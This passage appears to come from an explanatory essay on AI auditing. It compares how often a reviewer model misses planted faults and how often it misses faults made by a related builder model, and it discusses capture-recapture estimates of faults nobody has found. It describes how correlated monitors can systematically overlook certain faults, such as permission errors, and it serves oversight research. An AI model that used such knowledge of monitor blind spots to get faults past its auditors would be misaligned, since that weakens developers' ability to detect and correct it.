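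The ratio can differ between kinds of fault. Take a model that reviews code written by a related model:

| Kind of fault | Planted faults missed | Builder's own faults missed | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory errors | 10 of 100 | 5 of 50 | 1 |
| Wrong permissions | 10 of 100 | 25 of 50 | 5 |
| Both together | 20 of 200 | 30 of 100 | 3 |

The reviewer is independent of the builder on memory errors but badly compromised on permissions, where the developer should use a different checker. The combined figure would hide this difference and make the reviewer look moderately unreliable on everything. An update to either model can change the ratio, so Ghanem recommends measuring it again after each one.

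For values, researchers can already do the planted half of this measurement by training models with known bad objectives and counting how many an auditor misses. The other half requires a list of the faults that a model developed naturally, which nobody has. Sion and April had a milder form of this problem. Their builder made no mistakes, so they could measure how often the tests caught planted faults but not how often they would catch the builder's own.

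Developers learn of some natural faults from incidents, users and outside investigators, and they could check whether their audits had missed them, but they would have few faults to check. If an audit missed two of five such faults, its true miss rate could be anywhere from about 5% to 85%. If it missed 10% of planted faults, the ratio of the two rates would be between 0.5 and 8.5, a range too wide to show whether the auditor is better or worse than independent. The known faults are also probably easier to find than the rest, because somebody has already noticed them.

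Ecologists have a method for estimating how many animals they haven't seen, and auditors could try it on faults. Suppose one auditor finds 20 faults, another finds 15, and 10 appear on both lists. If the auditors work independently, the estimated total is

20 × 15 ÷ 10 = 30

The two auditors have found 25 different faults between them, and the method estimates a total of 30, so about five remain. If there were 20 more faults that neither auditor could recognise, the true total would be 50, but their lists would be the same and the estimate would still be 30. The method works only if the auditors are independent, which is what the developer was trying to find out.
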